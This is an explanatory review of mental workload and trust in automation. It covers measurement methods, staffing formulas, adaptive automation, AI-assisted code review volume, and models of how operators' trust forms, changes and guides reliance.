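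The questionnaire takes too long to fill in during a task, so it depends on memory and can miss a short peak in workload. Vogl and colleagues also asked for a single rating from 1 to 10 every 30 seconds, which catches more of the variation but interrupts the work.

A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. A researcher might ask a driver to press a button whenever a light comes on at the edge of their vision. If the driver responds more slowly in heavy traffic, driving is presumably using more of their capacity. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) cites studies that found this method sensitive to mental workload. But the extra task adds to the workload, and a conscientious operator may neglect the main job to do well on it. The task also mostly measures the kind of capacity it uses, so responses to a light may reveal little about how hard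 someone is listening.

A computer can continuously record physiological signals such as heart rhythm, pupil size and brain activity without the operator having to do anything. But these signals respond to many things besides workload. Pupils widen in dim light, for instance, so Vogl and colleagues recorded resting values separately for each of their two displays. They also asked participants to avoid caffeine for 16 hours and nicotine for 2 hours beforehand. An employer could hardly impose such conditions before every shift, and a moving aircraft or ship would add noise that a laboratory doesn't have.

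### How much can one operator handle?

A planner who needs to know how many operators to hire can start from utilisation, the share of an operator's time that the work takes up:

utilisation = arrival rate × handling time

Suppose a control centre operator gets 20 alerts an hour and each takes 2.5 minutes to handle. That makes 50 minutes of work an hour, a utilisation of 0.83. At 26 alerts an hour, the work rises to 65 minutes, a utilisation of 1.08. The operator can finish only 24 alerts an hour, so the backlog grows by two every hour. After eight hours, 16 alerts are waiting, and a new one will wait 40 minutes.

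Utilisation is an average, so it doesn't show when alerts arrive close together. At a utilisation of 0.83, if alerts arrive at random and each takes exactly 2.5 minutes to handle, queueing theory gives an average wait of a little over six minutes, which is fine for a routine fault but not for a fire. The formula also ignores differences in urgency and assumes that handling time stays the same however busy the operator is.

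People under pressure may rush, leave things out or run out of time. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) asked volunteers to classify objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not, in two-minute rounds. Each object took about 12 seconds, so ten filled a round and fifteen needed 1.5 times the available time, a utilisation of 1.5. A simple model, in which people classify ten objects properly and the computer guesses the rest, predicted the rates of correct detections and false alarms to within 0.1 of those measured. Because each round ended after two minutes, overload led to unfinished work rather than a growing queue.

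Designers of robots and drones use a different calculation, called fan-out, to estimate how many machines one person can run:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again. Together they determine fan-out, the number of machines one operator can handle. If a ship can sail unattended for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5, because the operator can attend to four other ships, for 3 minutes each, during those 12 minutes.

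At a fan-out of 5 the operator is always busy, because five ships need 3 minutes each in every 15-minute cycle. Five is therefore an upper limit rather than a sensible staffing level. The formula assumes that the ships need attention one at a time and that the operator can switch between them instantly. If the operator takes one minute to remember what a ship was doing, the interaction time rises to 4 minutes and the fan-out drops to 4. The formula also ignores emergencies, and one ship in serious trouble could occupy the operator while the other ships' 12 minutes run out. An employer deciding how many people to put on a shift needs a margin for switching time and emergencies.

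### Why automation may not reduce workload

Automation often reduces workload, for example by combining several readings into one display. But it may reduce work when the operator has little to do and add work when the operator is already busy. An autopilot gives pilots little to do in cruise, then needs reprogramming when air-traffic control changes the route shortly before landing. Earl Wiener called this "clumsy automation". Lynch and colleagues cite a fatal accident in 1973, when an airliner struck a seawall at Boston's Logan airport. Its crew had been concentrating on the indications of their flight director, an automated steering display, instead of on altitude, heading and airspeed.

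Quiet jobs also cause problems because, as Bainbridge noted, people are bad at watching for rare faults. During the Second World War, British radar operators missed more targets as their watches went on, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory. He had people watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. Within about half an hour they began to miss more of the double steps, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Paying attention when almost nothing happens takes effort, even though a count of completed actions would show hardly any work.

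Utilisation is therefore a poor guide to monitoring jobs. An operator who handles one alert an hour has a utilisation close to zero, and by that measure could take on many more ships. Adding ships may help at first by giving the operator something to do, but it also makes it more likely that two ships will need help at once. Lynch and colleagues report a proposal to keep operators involved by having them actively check the weather, the engine and the ship's performance. This will probably work better if the checks sometimes turn up something useful.

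### When automated output doubles

Automation can also add work by producing more output for people to check. In software companies, developers normally submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague reviews before they become part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI coding tools.

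The company came close to the target after ten months. Developers submitted about 12 per cent more pull requests when they first started using AI, and the increase grew as they kept using it. By the end of the study, the company had labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

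The utilisation formula predicts this. When twice as many cases arrive, a reviewer with the same working hours has to spend less time on each or leave some to others. The company's reviewers apparently did both, so the extra load reduced the thoroughness of reviews more than it created a backlog. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) includes a warning that the growing volume can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review. It also describes a firm, StrongDM, that instructs its AI agents that people must not review the code.

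It is less clear that quality suffered, because He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers had to undo or repair after merging. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or many of the earlier human reviews may have added little. Some defects may also take longer to appear than the study lasted. The software logs recorded what reviewers did but not how tired or hurried they felt, so the study is strong evidence about the amount of review work but only indirect evidence about mental workload. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limits on its use, and developers chose when to start using it.

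### Adaptive automation

Adaptive automation changes the division of work between operator and system during the job. Vogl and colleagues describe a three-step loop. The system first monitors the operator and the situation, using signals such as heart rhythm, eye movements and the current number of tasks. It then estimates the operator's state, such as how close they are to overload. Finally, the system takes over a task when the estimate crosses a threshold, and gives a task back when the estimate falls below a lower one.

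Each step can go wrong. A sensor reading may reflect excitement rather than overload, and a model that fits one pilot may not fit another. Even with a correct estimate, the system has to choose which task to take, when and for how long. If it returns a task without warning, the operator hasn't followed what happened in the meantime, so the handover can cause the peak in workload that the system was meant to prevent. Asking the operator to approve each change avoids such surprises but adds a decision. With a single threshold instead of two, a task could also pass back and forth whenever the workload estimate stayed close to the threshold.

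Vogl and colleagues tested two aspects of these handoffs with 24 US Army aviators. The participants did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, retuning radios, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. The automation could do any of these tasks about as well as a slightly above-average beginner. The simulator used workload estimates from IMPRINT because the researchers did not yet consider control by live physiological signals feasible.

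In the "transparent" version, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds, and let the aviator adjust some of the automation's decision rules. The "opaque" version had only a row of switches. With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a change, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handoffs, the system made the change itself. Every aviator worked for ten minutes in each of the four combinations.

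The researchers combined several measures of each outcome and reported effect sizes as η² (eta squared), which ranges from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of the remaining variation in scores associated with a factor.

| Outcome | Transparent or opaque display | Voluntary or forced handoff | Combination of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.35 | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.29 |
| Situation awareness | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
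| Trust | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.34 | 0.10 (not significant) |

Vogl and colleagues report that transparency raised operators' workload. They had expected it to lower workload, because operators would spend less effort guessing what the automation was doing. They also report that voluntary handoffs improved situation awareness and trust. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default, and explanations on demand or during training.

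The workload finding is weaker than it looks because the difference in the combined score came mainly from two performance measures: how efficiently the aviators multitasked (η² = 0.92) and how well they responded to the warning lights (η² = 0.46). The aviators did not report more workload with the transparent display, and their average NASA-TLX scores were between 59.9 and 62.2 in all four conditions. Neither pupil size nor heart rhythm differed significantly.

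The printed averages for those two measures also seem to show the opposite. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of performance scores so that higher numbers would always mean more workload. Undoing the reversal gives average multitasking efficiency scores of 0.62 and 0.64 with the opaque display and 0.76 and 0.83 with the transparent one, which would mean that the aviators coordinated their tasks better when they could see more. The warning-light scores show a smaller difference in the same direction. Either a reversed sign in the analysis or a mistake in the table would explain the conflict. Until someone resolves it, the study is good evidence that the display affected performance but poor evidence that transparency raises workload. The transparent panel also had extra controls, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing more from the effect of having more to adjust.

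### Choosing which cases to refer

An adaptive system can also control how many cases reach the operator, without sensing the operator at all. In the radar task that Kaza and colleagues designed, the automation first estimates the probability *p* that each object is hostile. It then either classifies the object itself or refers it to the operator. They set the cost of a false alarm at 8 and the cost of missing a hostile object at 12. If the automation decides, it picks the cheaper label, so its expected cost is the smaller of 8(1 − *p*) and 12*p*. If the operator decides, the expected cost is

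8(1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate + 12*p* × miss rate

where both rates depend on how many objects the operator has to classify in the round. The difference between the automation's cost and the operator's is the object's "referral index", the expected saving from handing it over. For each possible number of referrals, the program picks the objects with the highest indices and adds up the savings. It then chooses the number with the largest total.

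The simple model of 12 seconds per object illustrates the effect of load. When operators have time to follow the instructions correctly, they miss 13 per cent of hostile objects and raise false alarms on 4.6 per cent of the others. When there are fifteen objects and the operator has to guess on five of them, the miss rate rises to about 25 per cent and the false-alarm rate to about 20 per cent.

| Probability that the object is hostile | Cost if the automation decides | Cost if the operator decides, with ten objects or fewer | Cost if the operator decides, with fifteen objects |
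|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

The doubtful object is worth referring to the operator at either load. The probably harmless one is worth referring only while the operator has time, and at fifteen objects referring it would make the expected result worse. A rule that refers every slightly uncertain object to the operator as a precaution can therefore make the whole system less safe.

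Kaza and colleagues first measured how people's error rates changed with load, then tested the method on a second group. The method clearly beat a policy that referred seven randomly chosen objects in every round (p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²), even though only 14 people's results counted, but random choice is a weak baseline. In the researchers' simulations, a policy that referred a fixed number of well-chosen objects did almost as well as the one that varied the number, so most of the benefit in those conditions came from choosing the right cases.

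They also discarded anyone who completed less than 55 per cent of the tasks, which removed 10 of the 28 people in the first group. Some of them may not have been trying, but others may have coped worst with time pressure. If so, the measured error rates are too low for an ordinary workforce, and a system that relied on those rates would refer too much.

### Adjusting the display to the operator

Akash and colleagues had earlier built a system that adapts the amount of information on the screen. Participants in an online experiment searched simulated buildings for gunmen with advice from a robot that was right 70 per cent of the time. Searching in light armour took 3 seconds, plus a 20-second penalty if gunmen were inside, while heavy armour always took 7 seconds. At the lowest level of transparency, the robot gave only its finding and a recommendation. The middle level added a bar showing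 the danger its sensors had detected, and the highest added seven thermal images.

The system observed whether the participant followed the advice and how long the decision took. From these it estimated two hidden states, trust and workload, each either high or low. The workload part of the model was based on the response times of 196 people. In the model, decisions average about 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3 seconds under high workload. After each decision, the system updated its estimate and chose a level of transparency for the next building, balancing accuracy against speed.

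In tests with 197 new participants, constant high transparency led to the best but slowest decisions. The adaptive versions fell between constant high and constant low transparency on both measures, and the designer could shift them towards accuracy or speed by changing one weight. This is useful for choosing a balance between the two, but the experiment did not show that adaptation removes the trade-off.

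The workload estimate may also be inaccurate, because looking at seven images takes time and some of what the model treats as high workload may just be careful reading. Participants also sensibly took longer when the robot recommended light armour, where a mistake would have the worst consequences. A system that responded to every slow decision by showing less could take information away from an operator who was using it well. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that they built the model from missions in which the level of transparency stayed the same, so it could not account for the effect of a display that keeps changing.

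## How trust in automation forms and how it is measured

Akash and colleagues built an adaptive display that used people's acceptance of a robot's advice as a sign of trust. But people may follow advice they do not trust, for instance because checking it would take too long. Most psychologists therefore measure trust by asking people about it, but disagree about what trust is.

### An attitude or a willingness to be vulnerable

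Lee and See define trust as an attitude. The most widely used definition of trust between people, from Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995), is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, even without being able to monitor or control that party. The two definitions can disagree about whether someone trusts a system. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) give the example of drivers who say they trust a navigation system to find the best route in rush hour, then stay on their usual road. These drivers trust the system by Lee and See's definition but not by the 1995 one.

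Lee and See prefer to define trust as an attitude because intentions also depend on workload, self-confidence and other factors, which a definition based on intention would confuse with trust. The argument for defining trust as willingness is that trust matters most when someone has something to lose, and a good opinion of a machine means little if it never leads anyone to take a risk. According to Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, automation researchers probably took the word "attitude" from theories of technology acceptance, in which attitudes shape intentions, which in turn shape behaviour.

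Wisniewski and colleagues combine the two definitions. In their model, a person weighs how trustworthy the machine seems, which is the attitude, against the gains and losses they expect without it, and then decides whether to be vulnerable to the machine. Both camps could accept this sequence, so much of their dispute is about which step to call "trust".

Whether an operator should rely on a program depends on the operator's own accuracy as well as the program's. Suppose a program is right 90 per cent of the time and its operator would be right 95 per cent of the time. An operator who judges the program correctly but underrates their own skill may hand over a decision they should have kept. Comparing their trust in the program with its accuracy would not reveal this mistake.

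### From information to reliance

Lee and See describe trust as part of a loop. Its central sequence runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, an idea they took from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Lee and See's model also shows where the surroundings affect each step.

| Step | What happens | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The operator learns about the automation, usually from a display, and forms beliefs about it | Reputation, gossip, interface design |
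| Trust | The beliefs give rise to an attitude | Organisational structure, culture, a general tendency to trust |
| Intention | The operator decides whether to use the automation | Workload, perceived risk, self-confidence, the effort of switching it on |
| Reliance | The operator uses it or does the job by hand | Lack of time, mistakes in setting it up |
| Result | The automation performs well or badly, and the display shows some of this | Weather, poor maintenance |

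An operator on shore uses a program that proposes course changes to keep a ship clear of others. After seeing several sensible proposals, the operator comes to believe that the program judges distances well, and trusts it more. On a busy afternoon, the operator decides to accept its next proposal. The ship passes safely, which adds to what the operator knows about the program when the next proposal appears.

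The loop can also keep trust low. An operator who distrusts an automatic pump controller will run the pump by hand, and then cannot see that the controller has improved. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust did not fully recover in experiments after the automation became more reliable. Small initial differences in trust can therefore grow, as when one person tries the controller and learns to trust it, while someone slightly more doubtful never tries it. The problem is smaller for a program that only highlights possible targets, because an operator can ignore its suggestions and still see whether they were right.

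In the model, employers and cultures affect trust mainly through reputation, training and shared expectations. The diagram does not show the law as a separate factor, but Lee and See mention that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the job title. A certificate on an autopilot might work in the same way, but this is an analogy with trust in people. Lee and See acknowledged in 2004 that very few researchers had studied how context affects trust in automation.

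### What trust rests on

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in automation on three kinds of information. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers made it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended. The shore operator might trust the program because it has worked before, because they understand how it calculates distances, or because its makers designed it for crowded waters.

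These bases correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence in people. The comparison is weakest for purpose, because a machine has no intentions and can only reflect those of its designers. Users may still care about the designers' intentions. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that estimated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the explanation of the calculations, but they trusted the tool largely because they believed it was made by researchers rather than a company seeking profit.

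Trust tends to be more stable when it rests on several bases rather than one. An operator who knows only that a program has always worked has no reason left to trust it after a failure, but one who also knows how it works may see that the failure had an unusual cause. The bases do not develop in a fixed order. The psychologist Bonnie Muir expected trust to begin with predictability and end with faith, but she and Neville Moray later found that faith could come first. Their participants had read a description of the automation's purpose before seeing much of what it did.

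Lee and See also describe three ways in which people turn information into trust:

- The analytic route is deliberate reasoning, such as counting how many of the program's last 50 proposals were sound.
- The analogical route relies on categories, rules and other people's opinions. An operator might trust a new program because it comes from a maker with a good name.
- The affective route is emotional, such as the unease an operator feels when the program suddenly proposes a turn for no visible reason.

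They give emotion the largest role, and argue that it influences reasoning more than the reverse. Part of their evidence is a gambling experiment in which healthy people showed a bodily stress response and began to avoid risky choices before they could say which choices were risky. This supports a role for emotion in decisions under uncertainty, but the experiment did not involve automation. The evidence for the analogical route is more direct. In one experiment, false alarms made people respond more slowly to warnings, and gossip that understated the number of false alarms counteracted the effect.

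### Calibration, resolution and specificity

More trust is better only if the automation deserves it. Lee and See use three terms for how well trust fits what the automation can do. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches the automation's capability. Resolution is how well differences in trust reflect differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system all the time.

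Suppose three programs for detecting other vessels succeed 90, 75 and 60 per cent of the time, and three operators rate their trust in each from 0 to 100.

| Operator | Trust in the 90% program | Trust in the 75% program | Trust in the 60% program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 | 75 | 60 |
| Ben | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Carla | 78 | 75 | 72 |

Anna's trust is well calibrated and has good resolution. Ben trusts every program 10 points too much, but he distinguishes between them as well as Anna does. Carla's average trust is exactly right, but it varies by only 6 points across programs whose capability varies by 30. She would trust the best program too little and the worst too much.

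Suppose the middle program detects 95 per cent of large ships and 55 per cent of small boats, and both are equally common. Its overall detection rate is 75 per cent, so an operator with a single trust rating of 75 seems well calibrated but will expect too much of the program with small boats. The operator's trust has low functional specificity because it is the same for both kinds of vessel. It would also have low temporal specificity if it stayed the same when fog rolled in and the program started to miss more.

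People can be quite specific about which automation they trust when they have the information. In experiments with a simulated plant, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Calibration is harder to establish because a trust rating of 75 does not obviously correspond to a 75 per cent success rate.

### Three layers of trust

In a 2015 review of later experiments, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir sorted the causes of trust into three layers, according to where differences in trust came from. They searched for papers from January 2002 to June 2013 and kept those in which people worked with an automated system towards a goal and researchers measured how trust, or behaviour related to trust, varied with another factor. This left 101 papers containing 127 studies.

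Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, and it varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the difficulty of the task, the organisational setting and the operator's mood. Learned trust comes from knowing a particular system, either by reputation or through use. For example, people lose more trust in a machine that fails at something easy than in one that fails at something hard.

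*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) gives each layer of trust a timescale. Situational trust can change within seconds or minutes, learned trust over hours or days, and dispositional trust over years or decades. An experimenter with an hour per participant can therefore change situational and learned trust but can only measure dispositional trust.

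In this model, culture belongs to the dispositional layer, the employer to the situational layer, and a system's reputation among colleagues to the learned layer. The law has no separate place in this model or in Lee and See's diagram. The two models are compatible, since Lee and See's describes the steps by which trust forms and this one sorts its causes. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the layered model lacks clear methods for measuring each component and a precise account of how each affects trust. The review behind the layered model also accepted behaviour as a measure of trust, so some of the factors it lists may affect what people do without changing their attitude.

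### How trust falls and recovers

A simple equation can describe how trust follows experience:

new trust = old trust + *s* × (latest experience − old trust)

Here *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast trust changes. In 2006 Ji Gao and John Lee used an equation of this form in which the latest experience was the operator's belief about the automation's capability, and they included a random term for unexplained variation. Suppose that trust starts at 80, a good trial counts as 80, a failure counts as 20, and *s* is 0.25. A failure then changes trust by 0.25 × (20 − 80), or −15.

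| Trial | Automation | Latest experience | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 80 |
| 1 | Fails | 20 | 65 |
| 2 | Works | 80 | 69 |
| 3 | Works | 80 | 72 |
| 4 | Works | 80 | 74 |
| 5 | Works | 80 | 75 |

Each success closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so recovery starts quickly and then slows. Trust takes ten successes to return to within a point of where it started. With a larger *s*, trust would fall further and recover faster.

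In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray found a pattern similar to the equation's. Their participants ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or automatically. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell sharply when a pump failed on trials 26 and 40. Lee's thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes the effects of both brief and lasting faults as spread over several trials. In the equation, *s* represents this inertia.

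Lee and Moray's own equation has more terms than the simple one. In it, trust depends on the previous level of trust, the plant's output in the current and previous trials, and whether a fault occurred in either. An operator can therefore lose trust because of a fault even if the plant still produces plenty of juice. Under the simple equation, if a pump kept failing and every trial counted as 20, trust would fall towards 20 and stay there. Lee and See report that, in practice, trust falls until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. A small, unpredictable fault can also reduce trust more than a large, constant one.

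Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, studied trust over many more failures. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then asked them in 40 trials which of two images they had seen before. In each trial, participants chose an image, received a computer's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the computer from 0 to 100. The computer was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

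| First choice | Recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Bad advice lowered trust in the computer more when it led to a wrong final answer (−5.0) than when the person ignored it and was right (−3.7). Good advice raised trust more when the person had first chosen wrongly (+1.9) than when they had already been right (+1.2). The "latest experience" in the equation therefore depends partly on the person's own result, and an operator who escapes the consequences of a machine's error may learn too little from it.

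Yang and colleagues conclude that failures affect trust more than successes do, but the larger raw changes after failures do not prove that people give failures extra weight. In the worked example, one failure lowered trust by 15 points and the next success restored fewer than 4, although *s* was the same for both. Trust was already close to the level that successes supported, so it had much further to fall than to rise. By the same reasoning, a failure should reduce trust more when the machine is more reliable. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind, but because they split the participants into three groups, they could have missed a modest one.

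Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, allow failures to count more than successes. Their model keeps two running totals for each person, one for good experiences and one for bad, and predicted trust is the good total divided by the sum of both. Someone with totals of 8 and 2 has a trust of 80 per cent. If a failure adds 2 to the bad total, trust drops to 8 ÷ 12, or 67 per cent. Someone with totals of 80 and 20 also starts at 80 per cent, but the same failure lowers their trust only to 78 per cent. Trust therefore becomes more stable with experience, unlike in the simple equation.

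According to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, this model predicted people's ratings better than Lee and Moray's equation did, but it assumes that the automation's ability stays constant. Other researchers predict trust from the type of person. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) mentions one such group, which observed part of people's interaction with the automation, sorted them into "skeptical" and "confident" clusters, and used a different model for each.

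Guo and Yang's model also requires a result after every task. The officers of the Royal Majesty got none, and their misleading hourly plots would have counted as successes. Under any of these equations, their trust should have stayed high until the ship hit the shoal.

### Which causes have the best support

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, Schaefer and colleagues (2016) separated studies that compared groups from studies that reported correlations. For group comparisons, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A correlation, *r*, ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the proportion of variation the two measures share.

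| Type of factor | Group comparisons (*g*) | Correlations (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| The person | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| The automation | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| The environment | Too few studies | Too few studies |

The group comparisons came from 30 studies with 164 effects, and the correlations from 16 studies with 63 effects. Both kinds of study support the influence of the automation itself on trust, but the results differ for personal factors. In the group comparisons, personal factors matter almost as much as the automation, but in the correlational studies their correlation with trust is 0.16, which accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in trust, compared with about 17 per cent for the automation.

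In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) did a similar analysis of 65 articles on AI, covering chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. Characteristics of the person, the AI and the context were all statistically significant predictors of trust, as were many individual factors, including the AI's reliability and how human it seemed. They write that designers could use the findings to raise or lower trust as required. But making a system seem more human would raise trust without improving the system, which conflicts with Lee and See's advice to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust.

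Explanations are a common proposal for making AI more trustworthy. Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95 per cent confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), which means explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. They call this correlation "moderate" in their abstract, but it is weak by the thresholds they give later. Results also differed a great deal between studies, and chance explains only about a fifth of the spread (I² = 78 per cent). Their estimate of the variation between studies implies true correlations from almost zero in some settings to nearly 0.4 in others.

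The total of 90 studies should be treated with some caution. Atf and Lewis excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, but also state that 30 of the 90 measured trust by methods such as interviews and observation, without explaining how those studies produced correlations. The average correlation could also be weak even if explanations work well, because a good explanation of a bad system should make people trust it less.

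The best-supported cause of trust is the automation's own performance, with evidence from meta-analyses and from experiments that followed trust over time. A person's general tendency to trust also has support, though its effect is smaller. In the picture experiment, each extra percentage point of reliability was associated with 1.3 more points of trust at the end, and each extra point of general trust in machines with 0.45 more. This tendency is not the same as gullibility. In one study that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on it detected 53 per cent of automation failures, compared with 19 per cent for low scorers.

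There is much less evidence on how the employer, colleagues and culture affect trust. The finding about gossip, for example, comes from a single experiment on alarms. Kaplan and colleagues' result for context provides some evidence, but much of what they call context is the task itself, and they also identify areas that nobody has studied.

### Measuring trust with questionnaires

The most popular trust questionnaire, from a 2000 paper by Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury, has 12 statements that people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable". To get one score, researchers usually reverse the distrust ratings, so that 2 becomes 6, and average all 12.

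Jian and her colleagues began with words that people associate with trust, grouped the words statistically and wrote the statements from the groups. Expert reviewers for a database of scales at George Mason University note that the paper does not report how Jian's team turned words into statements, and that it is unclear whether the team tested the statements. The wording also fits some machines badly, since it is hard to know what it would mean for a pump controller to have integrity or behave in an underhanded manner. One statement, "I am familiar with the system", is not about trust, because people can be familiar with a machine they distrust.

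The questionnaire may also influence the answers. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues examined whether it makes people respond too favourably. They warned that such a bias could be widespread, because at least 100 reports had used the questionnaire unaltered.

Many other researchers change the questionnaire. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the “Trust in Automated Systems Scale”* (2025) warns that altering a questionnaire's components can easily undermine its validation. Some changes seem harmless, such as replacing "the system" with "the automated decision aid", as Yang and colleagues did. Dropping statements is riskier. Suppose two people both give every positive statement a 5, but the first rates the distrust statements 2 and the second rates them 4. Their full scores are 5.4 and 4.6. If a researcher drops the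 five distrust statements, both people score 5.0, and the difference in wariness disappears. A reader who compares the shortened score with a full one from another study could mistake the effect of the changed questionnaire for a difference in trust.

Researchers also have many questionnaires to choose from. McGrath and colleagues (2025) cite a recent review that found 30 separate scales for aspects of trust in technology. In the University of Padua thesis *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction*, Akyurt (2026) sorted 263 questionnaire items from 63 recent studies into performance, benevolence, integrity and overall trust. Two studies could each report a "trust score" even if their questions mostly covered different things.

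The picture experiment shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The same people gave a single rating after every trial and also completed Jian's questionnaire and an older one by Muir and Moray. All the averages are out of 100.

| Computer's reliability | Single rating after the last trial | Jian's questionnaire | Muir and Moray's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 57 | 51 | 53 |
| 80% | 74 | 54 | 56 |
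| 90% | 82 | 65 | 72 |

Average trust rises with reliability on all three measures, so any of them would show which group trusted the computer most. However, estimates of calibration depend heavily on the measure used. If a rating of 90 is the right level of trust in a computer that is right 90 per cent of the time, people using that computer trusted it 8 points too little on the single rating and 25 points too little on Jian's questionnaire. Resolution also differs: the gap in trust between the least and most reliable computers is 25 points on the single rating and 14 on Jian's questionnaire. Comparing a questionnaire score with a success rate is therefore not enough to show that operators trust a system too much or too little.

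Physiological signals don't depend on how questions are worded, but they are as ambiguous for trust as they are for workload. Li and colleagues report that lower skin conductance, a measure of sweating, goes with higher trust, but they also interpret lower conductance as a sign of lower mental load and less emotional arousal.

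## From trust to reliance

An operator's reliance on a machine does not always match their trust in it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies by Romeo and Conti (2025), describes an experiment in which radiologists rated advice as poorer when it came from an AI system but followed it anyway. According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because self-confidence, workload and other factors also affect whether an operator uses the machine.

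### Trust minus self-confidence

Suppose two operators both rate their trust in an automatic pump controller at 70 out of 100. One rates her own ability to run the pump by hand at 85, and the other rates his at 55. Although they trust the controller equally, she will probably run the pump by hand and he will probably leave it to the controller.

Lee and Moray proposed this explanation after their 1992 experiment with the simulated pasteurisation plant, and tested it in a second study two years later. Operators generally used an automatic controller when they trusted it more than they trusted their own manual control, and worked by hand when the reverse was true. Their model has this form:

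automation use = *a* × previous use + *b* × (trust − self-confidence) + *c* × individual bias

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* come from the data, and individual bias is a person's lasting preference for manual or automatic control. The model accounted for between 61 and 87 per cent of the variation in the use of the three controllers. Trust and self-confidence explain only part of that share, because the model also includes habit and personal preference.

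Operators can also misjudge themselves. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, cites a 1995 study in which people's confidence affected how much they used automation but poorly predicted their performance on the task. In another study, people who worked by hand before using the automation felt more confident in their own performance than people who started with the automation. A trainer might therefore change how much operators rely on a system by changing the order of the lessons.

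Patton ran three experiments. In the first, a simulated warehouse task, people used the automation more when their trust was higher and their self-confidence lower. Making the task harder did not change how much they used it, but it had not changed their self-confidence either. In the second, people had to detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In the third, which used the same ships, the workload people perceived influenced their use of the automation. Extra difficulty probably has to be obvious to operators before it leads them to ask for help.

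### A weak correlation across people

Many researchers treat use of a machine as a measure of trust in it. Patton and Wickens (2024) tested this practice in *The relationship of trust and dependence* by reviewing studies that had measured both. They use "dependence" to mean behaviour such as switching the automation on or following its advice. They found a low average correlation across people, so those who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

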